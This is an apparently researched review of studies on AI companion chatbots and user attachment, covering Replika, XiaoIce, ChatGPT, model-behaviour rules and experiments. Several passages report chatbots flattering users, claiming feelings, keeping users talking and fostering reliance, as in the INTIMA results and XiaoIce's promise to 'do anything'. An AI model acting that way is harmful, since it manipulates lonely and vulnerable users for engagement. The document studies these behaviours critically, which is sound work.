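Muldoon and Parke describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox" in which a company that promises to relieve loneliness can profit by prolonging it. They call the result "cruel companionship", adapting the theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism", which means attachment to a hope that prevents a person from flourishing. They cite Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They also stress that the company can change the companion's personality or price at any time, while only the user can be hurt.

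Zhou and colleagues, who designed XiaoIce, believe a chatbot can help meet the same needs. They print a long night-time conversation between XiaoIce and a woman who had recently broken up with her boyfriend, and they believe it helped her regain her confidence. They also say XiaoIce should help people connect with one another, and they built group-chat skills for that purpose. Many customers keep paying for subscriptions they could cancel, which is some evidence that they value the product.

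The disagreement is about whether people stay because a companion does them good. Muldoon and Parke accept that the interests of companies and users can align up to a point, and that the harmful pattern doesn't affect everyone. Their article is a theoretical argument about incentives, so it gives a reason to expect harm but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The designers' figures don't settle the question either, because a company would see long conversations and loyal customers whether people stayed because the companion helped them or for other reasons.

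Zhou and colleagues also warned that XiaoIce had a "perfect" personality that no human could match, and that people who talked to it for a very long time might become addicted.

### Written rules for general-purpose assistants

Makers of general-purpose assistants now publish rules on warmth and reliance, for a practical reason. Many people who start using these tools for other purposes turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, according to Lindahl (2026) in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*. Axios reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users, a small share of a very large number of people, send messages in a given week that suggest heightened emotional attachment to it.

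OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which tells the model to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself (OpenAI, 2025). In December, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced additional principles for users aged 13 to 17.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to judge which time is good for the user. Outsiders can't easily check the commitment, because it concerns the company's intentions in training.

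Warmth and avoiding flattery are defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec, and users can change some of these defaults. A user's writing style can shift the model's tone, but the model departs from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. Users can therefore make ChatGPT more affectionate within OpenAI's safety limits.

Companion products often give the character a past, moods and wishes. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI, describes a different aim, "warmth without selfhood", in which the model should sound kind without suggesting that it has an inner life. The essay acknowledges that people who are certain an AI isn't conscious can still become deeply attached to it, so removing the signs of a self may not prevent a bond.

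Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is engaging. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

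Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models can do, and that training sometimes teaches them behaviour that contradicts the spec.

### Testing models for companion behaviour

INTIMA tests how models respond when a user treats them as a companion. Kaffee and colleagues searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion" and chose 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they drew up a list of behaviours, such as naming the AI, declaring love for it or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote example prompts for each behaviour, 368 in total.

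The researchers sent every prompt to four models and used a fifth, Qwen-3, to grade the replies. It looked for four traits that encourage companionship:

- flattery or excessive agreement;
- human-like claims about feelings or experience;
- attempts to keep the user talking;
- suggestions that the AI is better than human company.

It also looked for four that set limits, such as directing the user to other people or refusing to play a human role.

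Google's Gemma-3, OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 all encouraged companionship more than they set limits, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. When a user said that only the AI truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this brightened its day "in a manner of speaking", Phi-4 mentioned professional counsellors, and Claude encouraged the user to look after their human relationships. Each model only rarely suggested that AI is better than people.

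When users expressed love or friendship, Claude was the model most likely to refuse a human role and to point them towards other people. When they described grief, loneliness or mental illness, it was among the least likely to set limits and tended to offer comfort instead. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer limits when users are most vulnerable. This fits Claude's results better than o3-mini's, since o3-mini often set limits in such cases.

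A high score for encouraging companionship isn't always a fault, because a follow-up question can count as an attempt to keep the user talking, and a considerate friend would ask one too. Longer replies were also more likely to show any of the traits. Kaffee and colleagues used the models without the persona or memory a companion app would add, so the results probably understate what companion products do. The four models came out between December 2024 and May 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

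INTIMA also tests replies to single messages, whereas bonds develop over many. To find out whether this matters, Kwok and colleagues had a language model play users with different worries and controlled how personal each message was, from small talk to deep emotional vulnerability. They could then give the model being tested the same final message after different conversations and grade its replies with INTIMA and two other tests.

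The earlier conversation changed the model's replies, particularly whether it accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. The total amount the user had confided mattered more than any one confession or the order of the confessions. The effect weakened but often lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk.

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human volunteers and workers who had supported people in recorded conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when users drew back from personal subjects rather than when they opened up. The simulated users may not behave like real ones, but the result means a model can pass a test that uses single messages and still respond differently to someone who has been confiding in it all evening.

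## Whether the bond with a companion counts as attachment

Many people say they are attached to their AI companion, but psychologists use "attachment" for a narrower kind of bond and disagree about whether companion users have it. De Freitas argued in 2026 that these users show all four established markers of attachment. In the same year, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues published a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't show attachment or a behavioural addiction.

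### What Bowlby and Ainsworth meant

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory in the mid-twentieth century, partly to explain why separation from their mothers distresses young children so much. He proposed that humans have an innate system that drives them towards someone protective when they are threatened. A toddler frightened by a barking dog, for example, runs to her father and holds his leg until she feels safe enough to go and look at the dog.

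Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth devised a procedure to observe this, called the Strange Situation. A one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother leaves for a few minutes and then returns. Ainsworth paid particular attention to the return. Infants she classed as securely attached greeted their mother, calmed down if they were upset and went back to playing. Some others clung angrily and would not settle, and some avoided her. Ainsworth regarded these infants as attached too, but insecurely, so a bond can be an attachment without doing the person much good.

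Later researchers extended the theory to adults, whose attachment figures are often romantic partners. They look for four markers:

- **Closeness sought.** The person wants to be near the attachment figure, physically or psychologically, and acts to stay near.
- **Distress at separation.** Absence or loss of the figure brings sadness, grief and longing.
- **Safe haven.** When frightened or upset, the person turns to the figure and finds comfort.
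- **Secure base.** Knowing that the figure is there gives the person the confidence to go and do other things, as the toddler did when she approached the dog.

Ainsworth also held that an attachment figure is a particular individual whom nobody else can fully replace. Some children in Turkle's study treated their Furbies this way. When their Furby broke, they wanted it "cured" and refused a new one.

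### Ties that resemble attachment

Ties other than attachment can bring a person back to the same app just as reliably. Someone who only likes a companion's jokes will be sorry if the app closes, and will download another. A commuter who habitually chats to Replika on the train may stop when she starts cycling to work, and hardly notice. Hours of use are therefore a poor guide to the bond. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a 2026 paper, points out that people with similar amounts of use may enjoy a companion casually, turn to it occasionally for reassurance, or make it central to how they manage their emotions.

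A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a public figure. A fan may feel that she knows a television presenter who has never heard of her, and cry when he retires. De Freitas treats such bonds as attachments that don't require a mutual relationship, whereas Impram and Szabo's team distinguishes them from attachment. Either way, AI companions don't fit the parasocial category neatly, because they reply to the user.

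Emotional dependence concerns how heavily someone relies on the companion. For example, a man might be unable to calm down after any argument until he has talked it through with his companion, and might panic when his phone battery dies. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review, describes dependency between people as excessive reliance that may become compulsive and displace other support, but says the evidence on companions does not establish a clinical disorder. Attachment and dependence can overlap, but a secure attachment should make time apart easier to bear.

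Addiction involves losing control. A student who is failing his courses because he role-plays until four in the morning, and who has deleted the app five times, has a problem whether or not he is fond of any character. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how Reddit users described such experiences. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the users reported that chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had tried and failed to quit, and that they felt distress when they couldn't get access. The most common type was escapist role-play, in which people became immersed in a fictional world. A person who changes characters every night can be addicted to such stories without being attached to any character.

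Attachment *style* causes further confusion because it describes how a person generally relates to others, for example by worrying about rejection, and does not show that the person is attached to a chatbot. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active companion users to examine how attachment style and age shape intimacy with AI. Another study, described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, used separate questionnaires for attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI and problematic use. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, a result that would hold even if none of them had a bond with the AI that Bowlby would have recognised as attachment.

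### What Impram and Szabo's team reviewed

Impram told Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, that the team wanted to know what researchers had measured before drawing conclusions from the labels those researchers used. The team covered work from 2010 to 2025. It separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from those that generate their replies, because a robot seal and a language model offer very different kinds of company. Ten of the 12 studies were peer-reviewed and two were preprints.

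One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Support is relevant to whether a chatbot serves as a safe haven, but people also get it from neighbours and colleagues they aren't attached to. Another study combined app reviews with an open-ended survey of 66 users. Reviews and survey answers can reveal what a companion means to someone, but they can't easily show whether that person explores more confidently because of it, as a secure base requires.

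The negative conclusion is therefore about the evidence and leaves open whether companion users are attached. It rests on a small and admittedly incomplete set of studies. The team had lost the detailed logs of its first search, so it checked every study again, removed two and added one it had overlooked. The mourning studies that De Freitas relies on most appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, after the period the review covered.

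Other reviewers have nevertheless found the same imprecision in how researchers measure these bonds. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review from 2026, covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship, and the other five used addiction frameworks even though they were examining attachment-like experiences. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some researchers adapted questionnaires about smartphones or social media, and some newer questionnaires may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT might then get the same score as a widow who can't sleep without saying goodnight to her companion.

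The quality of the studies is also a problem. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan worked alone and, like Impram's team, did not keep full search records, so another researcher might have rated the studies differently.

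### Do users seek closeness?

De Freitas's evidence for the first marker begins with interviews of 14 Replika users. They talked to it daily, for a few minutes to several hours, in spare moments or when they wanted support. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others made it part of their lunch break or bedtime.

He writes that these habits "resemble" proximity maintenance (seeking closeness). That is fair, but they also resemble how people use the radio, leaving it on while they work and turning it on at bedtime.

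His second piece of evidence is a survey that De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They recruited 101 people, with an average age of about 31, from Reddit communities for Replika users. Each person answered the same three questions, on scales from 1 to 100, about eight relationships in random order: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a frequently used app and their Replika. One question was whether they could count on that person or thing when something went wrong.

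These users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only the family member ranked higher. In a similar survey of ChatGPT users, the chatbot ranked below every human relationship. The contrast suggests that people who seek out or stay with a companion product have an unusually close bond with it.

The participants were enthusiasts who discussed Replika on Reddit, though, and De Freitas and colleagues do not claim that such users represent the general population. A rating of closeness is also a report of a feeling, whereas the marker concerns what people do to stay near someone. A widower may feel close to his late wife without being able to do anything to stay near her.

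The timing of conversations would be a better test. Attachment theory predicts that people seek closeness most when something has threatened or upset them, whereas people acting out of habit would open the app at their usual hour. Researchers could ask volunteers at random moments how stressed they feel and compare the answers with the app's records. Conversations that followed stress, even at unusual times of day, would make the case for attachment much stronger than the 14 interviews do, while conversations that clustered around a routine time such as the lunch break would be better explained by habit.

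### Grief after an update

The evidence on separation distress is stronger, because two companies changed their chatbots and thousands of people wrote about it at the time.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied to flirting with "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

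De Freitas and his co-authors collected 54,861 posts from the Reddit communities for the two products and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, gives the main results:

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

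The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points in the Replika communities and by 13 in the ChatGPT ones. Sadness and anger about loss also rose, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas reports that people in both groups who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to use language suggesting poor mental health and to want the old version back.

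Some of these posts could have come from angry customers who had not lost a friend. Erotic role-play was a paid feature, and Replika's subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. The researchers identified emotions from the words in the posts and did not assess anyone clinically. The people posting before and after the controversy may also differ, because an upsetting update prompts normally silent users to post.

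To distinguish grief from disappointment, De Freitas and his co-authors asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant or game character. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except a pet, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing it. This is the best evidence that users see the companion as something other than a well-liked product, because product loyalty should have raised both mourning and disappointment. Every item was non-human, so the result doesn't show how losing a companion would compare with losing a friend. People also often mispredict how strongly they will feel about an event.

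The researchers also ran controlled experiments to test for causation. De Freitas reports that these, together with the surveys and Reddit posts, show that updates which disrupt a chatbot's perceived identity cause separation distress and not just disappointment. The 2024 paper's explanation is that users track the companion's identity through its personality, much as people judge whether a relative with dementia is still the same person. That would help explain why the 12 Replika users interviewed by Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues for *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026) acknowledged that the companion's memory was faulty but did not feel that this held the relationship back much. Users may forgive a companion that forgets personal details more easily than one that stops being affectionate.

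Shutdowns are closer to a real loss than updates are. Banks, who proposed one of the definitions discussed earlier, studied users of the Soulmate app after they learned that it was about to close. She told Scientific American that dozens contacted her and that many were clearly struggling. They knew that the chatbot was not a person but, as she summarised it, saw their feelings about the connection as real. She recruited them through a forum where people were already discussing the closure, so the study probably missed users who were not much affected.

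OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users could recreate their companion's memories and quirks on another model, such as Claude, but those who spoke to the Guardian said nothing compared with the original. This seems to meet Ainsworth's condition that nobody else can replace the attachment figure. Refusing a substitute doesn't by itself establish attachment, though, since many Coca-Cola drinkers refused New Coke in 1985.

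Few companies prepare users for the end of a companion relationship. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that new rules to protect vulnerable users will make such endings more frequent, and reports that no platform has deliberately designed an ending.

Distress at losing access does not by itself distinguish attachment from addiction, because the Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study described it too. The two differ in what relieves the distress. A gambler who can't reach his usual casino will settle for another, but a child who has lost her mother will not settle for a kind stranger. To test which applies to companion users, researchers could recruit some who agree to a week without access, then give half of them their own companion back and the other half a new one that is equally warm and capable. Relief in the first group only would be strong evidence of attachment. If both groups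 felt better, the users had missed the activity rather than a particular companion.

The return of users' old Replikas in March 2023 came close to the reunion in Ainsworth's procedure, the part she found most informative. Users who then calmed down and got on with their lives would look securely attached, while anxious checking for the next change would fit the insecure pattern. De Freitas expects some of this checking because he argues that abrupt updates make a companion seem unreliable and can encourage anxious reassurance-seeking.

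### Do users turn to companions in distress?

Fairly good evidence shows that some users go to companions for comfort and feel better afterwards. The interviewed Replika users did so, and the participants in the closeness survey rated their Replika as more supportive than a close friend. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 (3%) said, unprompted, in answers to open questions that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. De Freitas also cites trials in which companions relieved loneliness for a short time.

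Attachment requires that a person turn to someone for comfort in preference to others, since people can also find relief in things they are not attached to, such as a diary, a hot bath or a telephone helpline. Researchers on adult attachment therefore ask whom a person would go to first when upset. Common Sense Media asked children nearly the same question, and few chose a chatbot, even among those who often felt lonely. Most of these children did not use companions regularly, so the answers are not conclusive, but they suggest that a chatbot is seldom a child's main safe haven.

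Researchers should put the same question to a representative sample of people who have used a companion for a year, then check the answers against whom they contacted first after a bad medical result or the loss of a job. A user who told the companion at once and her sister a week later would be treating it as an attachment figure. If she told her husband first and then discussed it at length with the companion, the companion would be a useful but secondary source of comfort.

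Audits have found that companion apps often respond badly to serious problems such as depression and self-harm. These failures matter a great deal for safety, but they are not evidence against attachment, because infants also become attached to parents who comfort them unreliably.

### Do companions give people confidence?

De Freitas considers the secure-base claim the most tentatively supported of the four claims. He cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion felt more connected to their university than students without one. He also notes that 18% of teenagers in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey had used companions to practise social interactions.

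Practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot is rehearsal, which a person can also do in front of a mirror. With a secure base, a person gains confidence from knowing that an attachment figure is there while they do something else. The college study comes closer to showing this, but an app that encouraged students to join a club could make them feel connected without their being attached to the app.

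In a 21-day randomised trial of 183 people, some chatted daily with a companion and others played word games. The companion had no overall effect on social health or relationships, but people who saw it as more humanlike reported greater benefits for their dealings with other people. De Freitas takes this as a sign that such effects depend on perceiving a humanlike partner. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike, and people keen to connect may both humanise a chatbot and get more out of meeting others. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

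De Freitas adds that researchers rarely compare these effects with those of other kinds of support. Testing for attachment requires that comparison. In one possible test, long-term users would face something mildly daunting, such as phoning a stranger or giving a short talk. Beforehand, researchers would randomly assign them to think about their companion, a close friend, a favourite app or an acquaintance. If thinking about the companion made people as willing to try as thinking about the friend did, and more willing than thinking about the app did, the companion would be working as a secure base. If users preferred to stay in and talk to the companion, the effect would be the reverse of the one Bowlby described.

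### A name for the bond

De Freitas draws his markers from studies of different people. The users who talked to Replika at lunch, the Reddit users who grieved and the students who felt closer to their university could be three separate groups, each showing only some of the markers. Attachment requires one person to show all of them toward one companion. On present evidence, a minority of committed users probably have the first three markers to some degree, and almost nothing is known about the fourth.

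Some researchers would give the bond its own name. *What is Digital Attachment?* defines "digital attachment" as a sustained and emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that responds, or seems to, and distinguishes it from addiction and parasocial ties. Nikolajczyk and colleagues call the relationships they studied hybrid, partly because users got emotional support from Replika without expecting to give any in return. This asymmetry has a parallel in attachment theory, since a baby gives its mother very little comfort, but it is unusual in adults, whose partners normally look after each other.

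A definition of attachment based on emotional investment is easier to satisfy than Bowlby's, but it supports fewer predictions. A user attached in Bowlby's sense would be expected to seek out the companion when frightened, to find no consolation in a copy and to be bolder when the companion is present. A user whose bond is only sustained and emotional may or may not do any of these things.

When a company closes a companion app, a user who only likes the app needs a refund, while a user attached to the companion may need notice, a chance to say goodbye and perhaps a way to keep it. De Freitas thinks that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and sees the danger in the company's power to change or withdraw the companion at any time.

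## Whether constant availability creates the bond

Zhou and colleagues published extracts from one man's conversations with XiaoIce over about nine weeks. In the first session he asked what it could do and whether it was human. Within two weeks he was chatting to it about a Japanese manga, and after four weeks he asked what kind of boys girls like. In session 42, about seven weeks in, he wrote, "Oh, you always respond in seconds." XiaoIce replied that it would do anything for him, and he said he had never had such a feeling before. In session 71, two weeks later, he told XiaoIce that a woman had just rejected him.

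His habit grew from about three conversations a week in the first fortnight to about one a day for the next five weeks and two a day in the last fortnight.

XiaoIce's designers chose this example, so it can't show how often such a bond forms. It also leaves open how much the quick replies contributed. XiaoIce presumably answered just as fast in the first week, when he was only testing it, so speed alone doesn't explain why he kept coming back more often. Anyone who attributes the bond to constant availability needs an account of how it builds up. The most plausible one has five steps:

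1. A companion answers at any hour, and turning to it has no social cost.
2. People bond with a figure they expect to be reachable and responsive when they are in distress.
3. Distress often comes when no person is free.
4. The companion brings relief, which makes the user likelier to turn to it next time.
5. With repetition, the user comes to count on the companion, and a bond forms.

If this is right, the same companion should win less attachment when people can reach it for only an hour a day.

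### Evidence for the five steps

Users value being able to reach a chatbot at any time. *Digital Companionship* surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 15 people from each group. Both groups liked the constant availability and what the paper calls "inexhaustible tolerance". A 51-year-old ChatGPT user said that no human being would put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A 40-year-old Replika user, whose disability limits her ability to leave home, valued the fact that Replika would probably not reject her or walk away. Availability can therefore include patience and the expectation that the chatbot will stay, as well as access at any hour.

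Other studies also describe chatbots as socially undemanding. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that people were drawn to chatbots because they were always available, let users stay anonymous, didn't judge them and didn't burden another person. One participant in *The Rise of AI Companions* sometimes preferred a chatbot to a real person because it would not judge them or "ghost" them (stop replying without explanation). These accounts explain why people like chatbots, but they can't show how much each reason matters.

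Attachment theory holds that people bond with a figure who is both reachable and responsive, so constant availability meets only half of the condition. A father who always came when his daughter called but then ignored her would give her little comfort.

There is less evidence that distress tends to come when nobody else is free. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A 23-year-old interviewed for *Digital Companionship* began confiding in ChatGPT after moving to a city where he felt isolated. Such cases are easy to find, but none of these studies recorded when users became upset and whether a friend was available then.

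Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that AI emotional support begins when a lonely user deliberately seeks comfort from a companion. Someone using ChatGPT to draft a difficult email may start to talk about the quarrel behind it. In that case the chatbot's advantage is that it is already open, even though the user's friends may be free.

In negative reinforcement, relief from something unpleasant makes a person repeat whatever brought the relief. This fits the behavior of participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, who expressed dependency after they had disclosed their problems and received support. One of them repeatedly took personal worries and relationship difficulties to AI companions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive their dependence on AI, found that frequency of use and changes in use over time seemed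 to be better indicators of dependence than session length.

### A bond with a chatbot that people met once a week

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions. Users who were more engaged with their companion also reported more attachment to it, but this could be because attached people engage more, so the result doesn't establish that constant availability creates attachment.

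The researchers then invited some of these users to talk to a new chatbot once a week for four weeks. It ran on GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to listen and respond. It had no name, face or biography designed to appeal to users, but it had access to the earlier conversations. After each session, participants rated it on the same scales they had used for their own companion, most of which ran from 1 to 7.

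| Gap between own companion and new chatbot | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship, such as being irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if unable to use it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The attachment ratings differed significantly only in week 2. By week 4, people rated their attachment to a plain chatbot they had talked to four times almost as high as their attachment to their own companion. On this evidence, a chatbot doesn't have to be available every day to get high attachment ratings.

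But the ratings were already close after a single conversation, which is too soon for a bond to have formed through repetition. Hwang and colleagues found that people's feelings about their own companion strongly predicted their feelings about the new one. These participants presumably still had their own companions during the rest of the week. Dropouts may also explain part of the recovery after week 2, since the group shrank from 110 people to 84 and those who disliked the chatbot had more reason to leave.

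The other two rows suggest that the attachment score measured something weaker than attachment in Bowlby's sense. Participants found the new chatbot clearly more replaceable than their own and expected to miss it less, and both gaps persisted. The study shows that experienced users can quickly warm to another chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how a newcomer becomes attached to one.

### Are diaries and televisions available too?

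A diary and a television are available at any hour, but few people grieve for either, so constant availability can't be enough to create a bond. De Freitas makes the same point in his comparison of attachment targets, which lists seven features he expects to strengthen attachment or caregiving and marks which kinds of target have them. He gives half marks for features that are present only partly or inconsistently, and "yes" in this table means either a full or a half mark.

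| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal: responds to what the person does | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empathetic: seems to understand feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Available: accessible reliably and on demand | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Sentient: seems to have an inner life | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validating: tends to affirm the person's feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
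| Non-judgmental: unlikely to criticise or reject | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Elicits caregiving: makes the person want to protect it | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the seven features, availability is the only one that objects have, and humans lack it, yet most people's strongest attachments are to other humans. De Freitas therefore doesn't attribute the bond to availability alone. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine all seven features, whereas every other target of attachment lacks at least two.

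The table lists hypotheses, not measurements. De Freitas describes the classifications as typical of each category, with exceptions. A list of features also can't show how much each one contributes or whether two of them reinforce each other. A defender of the availability argument can accept all this and respond that availability matters only in something that can reply.

### Why ChatGPT wins less affection than Replika

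ChatGPT answers back and is as available as Replika, but its users, unlike Replika's, rated it below every human relationship. *Digital Companionship* found a similar contrast between heavy users of the two products. Participants ranked 16 roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the highest. "Friend" averaged 13.0 among Replika users and 7.2 among ChatGPT users, and "partner" averaged 10.0 and 2.7. Replika users also reported much more love for their chatbot (6.6 against 2.4). The two groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally, but Replika users were more willing to trust it with personal matters.

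Replika and ChatGPT differ in more than manner, and their users differ too. Replika users had lower incomes, reported more depression and were more inclined to see human qualities in machines in general. Someone who wants a partner is likely to choose Replika in the first place. About a third of the ChatGPT users interviewed had also come to use it for emotional support.

Software updates provide a better comparison because the users stay the same. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, both services were still available at any hour, but they answered differently, and many users grieved. Their grief suggests that they were attached to more than constant availability.

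### Security, clinging and unpredictable rewards

Another difficulty is that, according to attachment theory, children whose parents respond reliably tend to become secure, while inconsistent care produces anxious clinging. A companion that always answers should therefore make people calmer about being apart from it. But the XiaoIce user went from three conversations a week to two a day, which one wouldn't expect if reliable responses had made the user more independent.

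De Freitas argues that abrupt updates and poor responses to a crisis make companions less reliable than their instant replies suggest. He recommends that designers keep companions consistently available because he thinks this supports secure attachment. Outages also make companions less reliable. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, one user reported having "a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable".

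This is a serious difficulty for the claim that constant availability produces emotional dependence, but less so for the claim that it produces attachment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests another way availability could do harm. It lists the absence of natural endpoints for the relationship among the traits that may hurt users. Human friendships often fade when people move or change jobs, but an AI companion can stay in a person's life long after it has stopped being good for them.

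Experiments on learning seem to point the other way again. An animal that gets food for only some of its lever presses usually keeps pressing longer after the food stops than one that got food every time. Gamblers likewise keep playing slot machines when they aren't winning, while a customer soon gives up on a broken vending machine. By this reasoning, a friend who replies only sometimes should be harder to give up than a chatbot that always replies.

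The comparison treats every reply as a reward. A companion always answers, but its software generates words partly at random, so some replies are dull and a few are unexpectedly moving. Users may therefore have constant access to an unpredictable reward, as they would in a casino. The animal experiments also measure how long a habit lasts after the rewards stop, whereas constant reward usually establishes a habit faster than intermittent reward does.

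### Do lonely people simply use companions more?

Loneliness might explain both the use and the bond. De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as people who want to be more social, have few offline friends, live in small towns or are going through hard times. They also note that earlier research on dependence left this possibility open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that signs of emotional dependence are correlated with heavy use, but the correlation can't show which came first.

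*Living with AI Companions* (2026) provides a little evidence. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. But all the participants could use Character.AI at any hour, so the study can't show what would have happened without constant access.

Of the 439 initially active users who answered again, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether, so constant availability evidently doesn't keep everyone using them. The share who stopped may be higher among those who didn't answer.

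Loneliness may explain who starts and availability may still explain who stays.

### Availability, responsiveness and demand

People often confuse three properties when they argue about "always-on" technology. Availability means the user can reach the product at any time. Responsiveness means its answer fits what the user said and seems to show understanding. Demand means the product prompts the user for attention on its own schedule.

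| | Availability | Responsiveness | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | High | None | None |
| Tamagotchi | High until it dies | Very low | High |
| ChatGPT in its ordinary manner | High | High for facts, lower for feelings | Low |
| Companion app | High, apart from outages | High | Varies with unprompted messages |
| Close friend | Limited | High | Some |

People grew attached to the Tamagotchi mainly because it made demands on them, so it offers little support for the idea that people bond with whatever is always available to them. Donath's comparison of the Tamagotchi with screen pets, which owners could switch off, is also about whether a pet could make demands, not whether its owner could reach it.

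A case from *Digital Companionship* shows that a chatbot can be available without being responsive. A 50-year-old woman asked her Replika whether unconditional love meant that it should tell her to delete the app. The character replied that he wanted a holiday of a week or two. She was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from the companion's memory. The app worked throughout, but she was upset because the character had written as though he were leaving.

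### Changing the warmth and keeping access the same

The best experiment on these questions varied the chatbot's warmth and gave everyone the same access. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and nobody had constant access to it.

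The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by changing the numbers inside the model. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, that pushes the model towards building a relationship. In simplified form,

new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector.

At λ = 1, the warmest setting, the model joked, confided in participants and claimed experiences of its own. At λ = 0 it behaved normally, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its manner, as they might have if the researchers had set it with written instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

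Warm models produced more signs of attachment than cold ones. On 100-point scales, people with a warm model felt 10 points more understood and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, which was the study's measure of separation distress. Attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and fell when the model became effusive. The median chatbot released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so ordinary products were already approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

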